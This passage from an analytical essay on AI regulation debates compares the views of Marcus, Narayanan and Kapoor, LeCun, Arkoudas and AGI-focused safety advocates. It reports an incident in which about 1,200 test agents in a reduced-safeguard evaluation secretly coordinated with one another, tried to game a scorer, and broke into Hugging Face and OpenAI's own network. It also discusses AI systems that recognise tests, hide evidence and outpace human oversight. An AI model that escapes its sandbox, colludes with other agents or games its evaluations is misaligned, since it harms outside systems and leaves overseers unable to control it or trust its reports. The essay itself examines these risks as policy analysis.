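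Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Marcus in assuming that the market will usually keep unreliable AI away from important work. Marcus could answer that chatbots are more like social media than like cars. Many of the harms he described to the Senate, such as fake news and gradual shifts in opinion, are hard to trace to one product, and they often fall on people who never used it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own history supports this argument. They write that steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants were dangerous in earlier centuries because companies could push the harm onto others, and they credit regulation with ending those races to the bottom. They would accept safety rules for AI wherever the market fails in the same way, but they would write them sector by sector.

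### Why they prefer resilience to limits on models

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI, such as licenses to build or distribute it, export controls on hardware, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. Building resilience still requires acting in advance, but the aim is to limit damage, whatever its source.

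A phishing attacker may ask a model only for a persuasive email. The request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because the rest of the plan is in the attacker's own software. Blocking all such requests would make the model useless to honest customers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message. To guard against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor favor screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against terrorists who don't use AI.

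They also think limits on models would fail. Many organizations know how to build capable models, and building them keeps getting cheaper. If a few companies supplied everyone, a single flaw could affect every product built on their models, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that had relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared when a model leaked.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praised the original essay as one of the wisest on AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). As they read him, Thompson accepts that AI will change the economy slowly but thinks its dangers justify "extraordinary" limits on what companies may release.

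Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organization to adopt AI. That part of their case depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They are fairly hopeful about cybersecurity. Automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and although anyone could download them, defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect a rough transition, and they worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have weak defenses. They also grant that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, but they don't think it would give them much, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

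By their definition, a measure is more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Marcus's safety review is less extraordinary by this test than the policies they mainly criticize. It does act on anticipated harm, but a company is directly responsible when its own chatbot gives lethal advice, and Congress would create the agency by passing a law. Their criticism applies more strongly to the review's role in preventing misuse, because a reviewer is hardly better able than the model to predict what a criminal will do with an ordinary email.

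Marcus's best reply is about cost. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but someone has to pay to protect the hospitals and schools. Marcus compared AI companies to factories that pollute a river. In that comparison, resilience means that the towns downstream buy their own filters. The towns may need filters anyway, because some pollution gets through under any law, but that doesn't justify letting the factories pollute for free.

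### The rules they do support

Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and the spread of AI a false one. They support many rules, several of which overlap with what Marcus asked for in 2023.

| Subject | Narayanan and Kapoor | Marcus in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Required of developers of high-stakes systems | Disclosure of training data |
| Outside research | Legal protection for researchers who study AI's safety | Power for independent scientists to evaluate systems |
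| Audits | In favor | In favor, with power to recall products |
| Incidents | Required reports of adverse events, and protection for whistleblowers | Not on his list |
| Regulators | Several, with rules suited to each sector | A national agency that also coordinates existing ones |
| Licenses | Against licensing the development or distribution of powerful models | Licenses for all deployed generative AI |
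| Publishers' work | Possibly compulsory negotiation, with a regulator overseeing it | Consent of the copyright owner |

They would also strengthen social safety nets and have governments consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. They acknowledge that some of their measures, such as promoting open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever appeared, so they advise governments to pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

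The program's practical weakness is that it needs a competent government. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan described society's preparedness for catastrophic risks this way: "We have work to do but we're on track." By May 2026 he and Kapoor called governments' record on resilience underwhelming. They saw no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the argument about superintelligence support. They want Washington to build early warning systems, get agencies to cooperate and spread information quickly to those who need to defend themselves. Marcus had much of this work in mind for his agency, so someone who believes in resilience could support the agency but oppose its power to license.

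### LeCun's case for open models

In general, LeCun has long favored regulating particular applications of a technology over regulating the technology itself, as he said in The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). He later told Wired that he saw no sense in regulating AI research and development, and that industries using AI would still have to obey their existing rules, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*.

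LeCun's scientific views are closer to Marcus's than Narayanan and Kapoor's are. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said he had no doubt that machines would one day match humans in every domain, but that this would take a few conceptual breakthroughs. He thinks AI needs world models that predict the results of actions, and AMI Labs is trying to build them. In a June 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said human-level intelligence would take much longer than two or three years.

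LeCun's main argument in that speech was political. He expects AI assistants to stand between people and nearly all the information they receive. Every assistant has biases, so if a few American and Chinese companies own all the assistants, they will influence the culture and politics of everyone else. Open models would let a country or a university adapt its own assistant. He said people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers. Marcus shares LeCun's fear, but he wanted disclosure and outside scrutiny of the big companies' models, whereas LeCun wants people to have alternatives to them.

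LeCun objects most strongly to limits on access. When the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, he compared the decision to banning the printing press. Kitson (2026) quotes him in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He thinks people have greatly exaggerated the danger that criminals will use AI for hacking or bioweapons. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that email had also brought spam and scams, and that people had fixed those. That overstates the success against scams, since much of the worry about AI concerns better phishing.

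LeCun's comparison with printing depends on his premise that an LLM mostly stores and repeats what people already know. If that is true, restricting it is a kind of censorship. Marcus could accept much of this description and still reject the conclusion, because an LLM, unlike a book, can order chemicals or log in to a server. LeCun also makes an exception for mathematics and coding, where he says AI can invent new things because a computer can check the results. This exception is a problem for his argument because hackers need code above all, and they can check an attack by seeing whether it works.

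In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he called them "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. He may well be right, but OpenAI did not prevent this one. A preventable accident is evidence for what Marcus has argued since 2023, that companies neglect precautions they could take. A rule requiring secure test environments would also fit LeCun's diagnosis.

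LeCun made a similar concession in Seoul that October. He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. But aviation is safe partly because regulators write the standards and can ground planes that don't meet them. LeCun also said that developers can fine-tune LLMs (train them further) to withhold dangerous answers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also favor open models, think such training is too easy to get around to be a main defense. Open weights weaken this defense further, because anyone who downloads a model can train the refusals out.

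Open weights are probably where LeCun and Marcus conflict most directly. In November 2026 LeCun accused Dario Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and Amodei could stay in control. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reports that Anthropic denied ever seeking a ban. LeCun was replying to a clip of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can monitor how people use it or take it back. That is true whatever Amodei's motives were, so Marcus's agency could not recall an open model after release or expand its use in stages. The agency would have to either treat publication as full deployment and review the model strictly beforehand, which is the sort of control LeCun opposes, or exempt a large share of the world's AI.

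LeCun is open to some compromise. He told Manyika that safety or geopolitical concerns could justify a higher threshold for publishing research, although secrecy would slow progress. Marcus could ask for such a threshold without accepting that all open models should need a license.

### Arkoudas and rules by sector

Arkoudas gives the fuller argument for regulating uses in his 2024 essay *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*. He notes that faulty conventional software has done far more damage than AI, yet hardly anyone campaigns to regulate software in general. He thinks people are right not to, because a student's tic-tac-toe program has nothing important in common with the code that runs a nuclear reactor. In the United States, the agencies that oversee software for particular uses each know the problem they are trying to prevent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees software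 in reactors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in airplanes, and the Food and Drug Administration in medical devices.

He would treat AI the same way. He considers an "FDA for AI systems", which is roughly what Marcus proposed, completely impractical. He also objects to the European Union's AI Act because its four risk levels for AI systems apply across every field. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object to laws that label a whole field, such as hiring or insurance, as high-risk. Within one field, some software makes decisions about people's lives while other software only turns scanned pages into text.

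Arkoudas would ask of any proposed rule what harm it prevents, in what setting, at what cost and with what side effects. His example is money laundering. Criminals use cryptocurrency for it, but most laundering still relies on traditional methods, so he would have governments pursue laundering however it is done rather than "regulate blockchain". He also cites past panics about technology, such as some people's fear that train passengers would melt at 50 miles an hour.

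The comparison with ordinary software proves less than he suggests. By 2024 conventional software had run banks, hospitals and airlines for decades, while LLMs had been in wide use for about two years, so the total damage from each is little evidence of which is more dangerous per use. The comparison might also show that the law is too lenient about bad software. His collection of past panics covers only technologies that people feared too much, so it leaves out thalidomide, the drug Marcus cited, whose dangers people underestimated.

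The main question between Arkoudas and Marcus is whether every serious harm from AI belongs to a sector that someone already regulates. If it does, a new agency would mostly duplicate existing regulators' work. The obvious reply is that a general-purpose model is used in every sector at once. The attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for Arkoudas because it began in a laboratory's own test. Such an attack is already illegal under hacking law, but the FAA and the FDA have no reason to inspect an AI company's sandboxes. Marcus wanted his agency partly to find such gaps, and Arkoudas's questions would help decide which of them deserve a new rule.

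### Critics who start from present harms

The pause letter of March 2023, which Marcus signed, cited a 2021 paper by Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper had popularized the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, on the view that they string words together by probability without understanding them. Its authors were unhappy with the citation and replied within days in the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), which they published through Gebru's organization, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

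The harms of "so-called AI", they wrote, "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems." They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data to enrich a few companies, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. They also thought companies should have to disclose their training data and be responsible for making their tools safe. They agreed with parts of the pause letter, including its call for watermarks on synthetic media. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as saying that "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed those parts by turning attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds".

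Critics of AI hype argue, in part, that if people come to see AI as a mind that may one day act for itself, they will think less about the responsibility of the managers who chose the training data, hired the labelers and decided to release the product. Meredith Whittaker, a cofounder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, said that ChatGPT had added "a kind of plausibility" to the idea that AI was human-like. Arkoudas quotes her with approval, though he favors much less intervention. AI Now's 2025 report Artificial Power develops the point, describing AGI as a mythology that helps companies win support and avoid scrutiny. It calls for rules that put the burden of proof on companies, and for stronger organized labor.

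Critics of AGI talk disagree about whom it helps. LeCun told Forlini that warnings of extinction were the worst marketing campaign imaginable and bad for the whole industry, though he also accuses Amodei of using them to get rid of competitors. Both could be true, since warnings that frighten the public might still help one company obtain a favorable law. But the fear is evidently sincere among some employees. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at the leading laboratories had sought counseling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm. Executives may still exploit that fear for commercial reasons.

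Marcus blames AI's harms on unreliable technology in the hands of irresponsible companies, while the present-harm critics put almost all the blame on the companies. He still shares many of their demands, including disclosure, watermarks and payment for creative work, and by 2024 he too was accusing some executives of talking about doom to distract from present harms. Unlike them, he does not treat concern about much more capable AI as hype. He thinks such AI will come eventually, and he wanted institutions in place before it does. People who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether talk of extinction in fact draws attention away from present harms.

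The difference matters most for AI that works well. Software that accurately measures every pause warehouse workers take and helps their employer fire the slowest might easily pass a reliability review, but rules on labor and accountability could forbid it. Those rules would do less to stop a coding agent from deleting a customer's database, even if its maker had paid its labelers well and licensed all its training data.

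## Safety advocates who expect AGI soon

Safety advocates who expect AGI soon want AI regulated now mainly because they think time is short. They argue that nobody yet knows how to keep control of AGI, and that finding out could take longer than the time left before it arrives.

### Russell and Bengio's testimony

On July 25, 2023, ten weeks after Marcus testified, the same Senate subcommittee questioned Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell's view of LLMs was close to Marcus's. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) said they were probably one piece of the AGI puzzle and doubted that more data and computing power would be enough. He thought AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, including a consistent world model and a way to plan over long periods.

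Marcus and Russell differed over what to do while those breakthroughs were missing. Russell told the senators about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in a speech in September 1933. The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that it is better to prepare now and have time to spare than to prepare too late.

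One famous wrong prediction is weak evidence of how often skeptics are wrong, as are the past panics Arkoudas cites of how often alarmists are. But Russell's argument works even if Rutherford's mistake was unusual, provided that preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late. That is plausible for safety research and inspections, but less obvious for limits on who may build AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would leave society more fragile.

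According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Bengio said that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could be "within a few years or decades". He was most worried about the short end of that range, around five years, because governments and researchers would need longer than that to prepare. Marcus had been about as unsure of the timing, but he did not base his argument on it.

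Russell and Bengio both supported licenses and independent audits, as Marcus did, but they also proposed measures for systems more dangerous than a chatbot that gets facts wrong. Russell wanted a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and Bengio wanted secure laboratories under international oversight to develop defenses against rogue AI. Russell admitted that nobody could yet write a test to identify systems that might cause extinction, so he proposed simpler rules in the meantime, such as pulling a system from the market if it defamed real people. To comply, developers would have to learn how to make AI predictable and controllable, which would also help with more powerful systems. Marcus made a similar argument, that current AI is a rehearsal, but Russell explained how a rule about chatbots might improve the science.

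### How AI could speed up its own development

In 2023 Russell and Bengio could point to rapid progress but had no detailed account of how AGI would arrive. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo published one, *AI 2027*, with Lifland, Larsen and other colleagues. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI to build better AI. Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit.

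The process starts with programming. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a Senate subcommittee that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies are now training AI to do the rest of the research, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told the same subcommittee that Anthropic's Claude made the code for training a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026 (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*). Claude also led 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent that February.

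Next, progress speeds up, because a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, and each improvement makes the next generation better at research. An older talk, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, attributes roughly half of recent AI progress to better software and suggests that full automation might make software progress ten times faster. If the other half, mostly more computing power, continued at its old pace, AI would advance 5.5 times as fast overall. If Congress then took two years to pass a law, AI would advance as much in that time as it would have in 11 years at the old rate.

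Several things could prevent this acceleration. Experiments need expensive chips, developers have to train new models from scratch, and the easy discoveries may run out. According to the talk, none of these is sure to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, so more research may not bring proportionally more progress. They expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but compares the change to the slope of Mount Everest, which is also gradual and still dangerous to ski down.

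Finally, oversight falls behind. Kokotajlo compared people at today's companies to managers with AI employees, and said that after automation they would be more like a board of directors, relying on the AI's own explanations of what the company was doing. He gave three reasons to think they would miss signs of trouble. AI systems increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Researchers are losing the ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading the notes it writes as it works. And AI is becoming so good at hacking that it might hide the evidence of what it has done.

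The first of these steps has the most evidence. Estimates of the size of the later acceleration still rely on models, though Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

### When they expect it

Kokotajlo told the senators that he put the chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. His group, the AI Futures Project, also forecasts an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

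In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple way to check that date. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was speeding up a company's programmers by a factor of 2, a gain of 1 over their unaided speed. He also estimated that this gain was doubling every 5 months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of about 20, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

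The result depends more on the trend continuing than on where it starts. Kokotajlo's lower bound for *u* was 1.04, based on a study by the evaluator METR. If the gain still doubled every 5 months, starting from 1.04 would delay the milestone only until about spring 2030. But the evidence for that doubling time is weak, because it comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speedup, and the project thinks they probably overestimate it.

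The project also made forecasts from AI companies' revenue and from the length of tasks that AI can complete, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their views. One of them, Brendan Halstead, did not fully trust the model and put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60 percent. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

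The group also compared *AI 2027* with what had happened since and estimated that real progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. Not every author had considered 2027 the most likely year. When the scenario came out, Eli Lifland's median for a similar coding milestone was 2030. If programmers' gains from AI stop growing, that will be much stronger evidence against the group's forecasts than 2027 passing without AGI, which would be only weak evidence.

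### Their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, responds to the argument that AI will spread slowly because people are careful with it. The group thinks the most aggressive users set the pace. Hospitals were slow to adopt software that predicts sepsis, but 76 percent of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that many people use AI without relying on it much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

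That reply is sound economics, but it does not address self-improvement. In the group's scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies already use their newest models, with no regulator or cautious hospital board to delay them. A laboratory could automate its research in a few years even if society took decades to reorganize around AI.

The group also argues that restricting AI's access will not be enough. It values these restrictions while AI is close to human ability, and in its scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But it compares superintelligence to a hostile intelligence agency. Good passwords stop ordinary criminals, but a spy service must also make sure its own agents are not working for the enemy. The comparison assumes that AI will become far more capable and hostile to its operators' aims. Narayanan and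 Kapoor doubt that capability must lead to power, so the analogy will not persuade them. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence, because the AI agents reached a target outside the laboratory even though no one had decided to give them that power.

One of the group's examples supports Marcus at least as much as it supports short timelines. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated its chatbot Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. xAI briefly took it down, then restored it. The group uses the episode to show that companies deploy AI carelessly. Marcus had drawn the same lesson from Microsoft's Sydney chatbot two years earlier, and neither episode depended on AGI being near.

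### What worries them about Marcus's route

Advocates can welcome Marcus's conclusion and still think his reasons lead to the wrong laws. One worry is that a reviewer looking for made-up facts and erratic behavior might approve an AI that works well but is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Kokotajlo said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone through some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. The attack also happened during an evaluation inside OpenAI, which Marcus's review of mass releases would not have covered.

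Marcus could answer that an agent that attacks a website without being told to is unreliable in the ordinary sense. His safety case could require evidence about a system's goals as well as its errors. This is a good answer about what reviewers should examine, but it doesn't fix the timing of the review. A law would also have to cover models that companies use only internally.

Long timelines also create a political problem, because a senator who hears that AGI may take 50 years can reasonably leave it to a later Congress. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be a mistake even if the forecast were right. It says people wish earlier generations had dealt with antibiotic resistance and the national debt, and argues that cheap precautions would be worthwhile for an AI crisis 25 or even 100 years away.

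Marcus did not ask Congress to wait, because the harms he described would justify a law regardless of whether or when AGI arrived. A focus on AGI can also be a reason for delay, as it was when Altman proposed licensing only for more advanced models. If advocates tie the case for a law to a date and the date passes, legislators may stop listening. Marcus's argument avoids that risk, but it gives Congress less reason to write rules for systems much more powerful than today's.

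The hardest objection for Marcus to answer is that making AI more reliable could make it more dangerous. If an agent had to complete 100 steps in a row to carry out a cyberattack and got each step right 99 percent of the time, it would succeed in 37 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it would succeed in 90 percent. Customers would also trust the more reliable agent with more access. And Marcus wants world models to stop AI from making up facts, but Russell thought they were among the breakthroughs AGI still needed.

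Marcus can reply that the same improvement would make an agent better at obeying limits, and that he also asked for research on AI that can reason about human values. Russell would support him, having told the senators that predictability is as essential to safe AI as it is to an airplane's autopilot. So the effect depends on what becomes more reliable. An agent that is better at completing tasks but no better at respecting limits is more dangerous than the one it replaces. After Hugging Face, Amodei feared that a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

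Advocates still want skeptics on their side. The AI Futures Project called Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies" because both groups support transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reports and international cooperation. These measures would help outsiders see whether a company was close to automating its research. Skeptics' support is also useful because opponents of regulation often say that companies warning about AGI are engaging in hype or want rules that hurt their competitors. It is hard to accuse skeptics of this when they think the companies are exaggerating what they have built.

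### Bans, pauses and pacing

People who think AGI may be close disagree about how much to slow AI development. The strictest proposals are the Sanders-Casar ban and the halt sought by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Kokotajlo suggested a more limited step to the senators, cutting the share of computing power that Anthropic and OpenAI each spend on AI research and development to perhaps 10 percent. Recent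 estimates put that share at around half.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask it to begin slowing development.

Amodei wants to slow AI development but opposes a pause. He argued in September 2026 that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the weak models of that time would have taught researchers almost nothing about dangerous ones. He wrote that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His argument conflicts with Russell's advice to prepare early, at least for technical research. It is weaker as an argument against creating an agency early, since inspectors can gain experience and legal powers before the most dangerous systems exist.

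The law Amodei outlined that November would require outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a dangerous model's release, or even its training and internal use. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland supported most of this but estimated that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. He thought Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

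Lifland and Amodei mainly disagree about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough. Amodei thinks companies can build AI safely and that democracies must not let authoritarian states get there first.

Critics of the industry have a different objection to Amodei's plan. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei was worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. That was a fair criticism of Anthropic's voluntary commitments. Amodei's November proposal includes the power to block models, which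 would largely address the criticism if Congress passed the proposal.

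## Can AI be too unreliable to trust and still dangerous?

Marcus thinks AI is dangerous partly because it is unreliable, while safety advocates fear that greater reliability could make it more dangerous. Both can be right, because how reliable a system has to be depends on who is harmed when it fails.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle refunds. Each refund the agent gets right saves $10 of a clerk's time, and each one it gets wrong costs $1,000. If *p* is the agent's success rate, the company breaks even when 10*p* = 1,000(1 − *p*), so the agent has to be right about 99 percent of the time. Now suppose a thief uses an agent to break into bank accounts, gains $1,000 from each success and spends 10 cents on computing for each failure. The thief breaks even at a success rate of about 1 in 10,000. The failed attempts may also lock customers out of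 their accounts, but that harm doesn't fall on the thief.

Long tasks widen the gap between the reliability that legitimate users need and the reliability that attackers need. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 50-step task about 60 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), which is too seldom for most employers. At 92.5 percent per step, it will finish only about 2 percent of the time, which is too seldom for any legitimate customer. But an attack that works 2 percent of the time has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent tries (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.982).

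The 60 percent figure assumes that errors are independent, that they are equally likely at every step, and that any error makes the task fail. Agents that catch their own mistakes do better. Agents whose errors cluster in a few hard tasks also do better on average, although they rarely finish the hard ones.

The 98 percent figure assumes that the tries are independent, that retrying takes little effort and that nobody notices the failures. The tries aren't independent if the agent can always break into 2 percent of companies and never into the rest. In that case, 200 tries at one bank are no better than one. But an attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can try 200 different ones and still have about a 98 percent chance of getting into at least one. Failures of this kind therefore protect a particular company better than they protect the public.

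Retrying takes little effort with phishing emails, but each new attempt to grow a pathogen takes materials and weeks of laboratory work. Detection can also greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If each failed try had a 5 percent chance of alerting a defender who then shut the attacker out for good, the attacker's chance of ever getting in would fall from 98 percent to 29 percent. The defenses that Narayanan and Kapoor favor, such as email filters and checks on orders for biological materials, work largely by making attempts take more effort or by making them easier to notice.

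### The objection from competence

Serious misuse takes competence, so the less able a system is, the less it adds to what attackers can already do. A 2 percent success rate at breaking into a power grid would be impressive. If the attack worked one time in 10 million, 200 tries would give the attacker a 0.002 percent chance of success. Criminals also had automated hacking tools long before chatbots, so the added danger depends on how much AI improves on those tools. This is a problem for Marcus's argument, because a system that adds a lot is no longer mediocre.

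The objection applies only to misuse. Replit's assistant needed no special skill to delete a customer's database, only permission.

Even among misuses, the objection that unreliable AI can't be dangerous is weaker when attackers can easily tell success from failure. A thief trying passwords knows at once whether one works, so he can ignore 199 failures and use the one success. Someone who follows AI-written instructions for making a pathogen may not find out for weeks that one step was wrong, and might have done better with a textbook. The objection is therefore weak for fraud and simple hacking but much stronger for AI-generated pathogens, one of Marcus's own examples of a possible catastrophe. That example requires AI that is very good at biology, even if it has other faults.

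AI could be very good at biology or hacking without being close to AGI, so the objection doesn't show that only systems close to AGI are dangerous enough to need urgent regulation.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

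The trouble began with tasks the agents couldn't do, some of which were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the codes. METR found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts, such as Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, had supposed that the AI was after an answer key. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got the codes, so the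 attack did not improve their scores.

The agents took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Over the following week they broke further into OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI said no customer data was affected.

METR's report is better evidence of what the agents did than of who was to blame. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely on AI agents to analyze most of the transcripts, and they described these agents as often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026) notes in his summary that the investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

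Most of the evidence of negligence comes from elsewhere. OpenAI's timeline shows that an agent left a message for other agents on May 12, during training. One team noticed such messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand their significance. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the decisive alert only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

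The incident shows how much it matters to assume that agents' attempts are independent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to communicate, there would be an 86 percent chance that at least one would find it. Once one agent had shared the method, the others could use it without having to find it themselves. So 200 agents that share their discoveries can achieve far more than 200 separate tries, even though repeating an impossible task 200 times achieves nothing.

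People disagree about how much skill the attack took. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison (2026) the day after OpenAI admitted its role, thought a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have done something similar in most networks, given the right software around it. Some of the work was easy, since the agents used working credentials that people had left in public. But the agents also found previously unknown security flaws and organized hundreds of participants. The objection from competence is not much comfort about hacking, whether or not Ptacek is right. If he is, serious hacking takes less competence than the objection assumes. Otherwise it takes a leading model, but such models now exist, and OpenAI expects open ones to catch up soon.

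### Four readings of the incident

Marcus was fairly restrained at first. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he called the result a kind of upper bound, because a released product's safeguards might have prevented it, and noted that the system was following instructions and had not set itself any high-level goal. But he expected more such incidents, because every guardrail so far had turned out to be leaky. By September he was calling for a boycott and a pause. He wrote that the problem was that the machines were too unreliable, not "too smart", and that people were rapidly giving them too much power.

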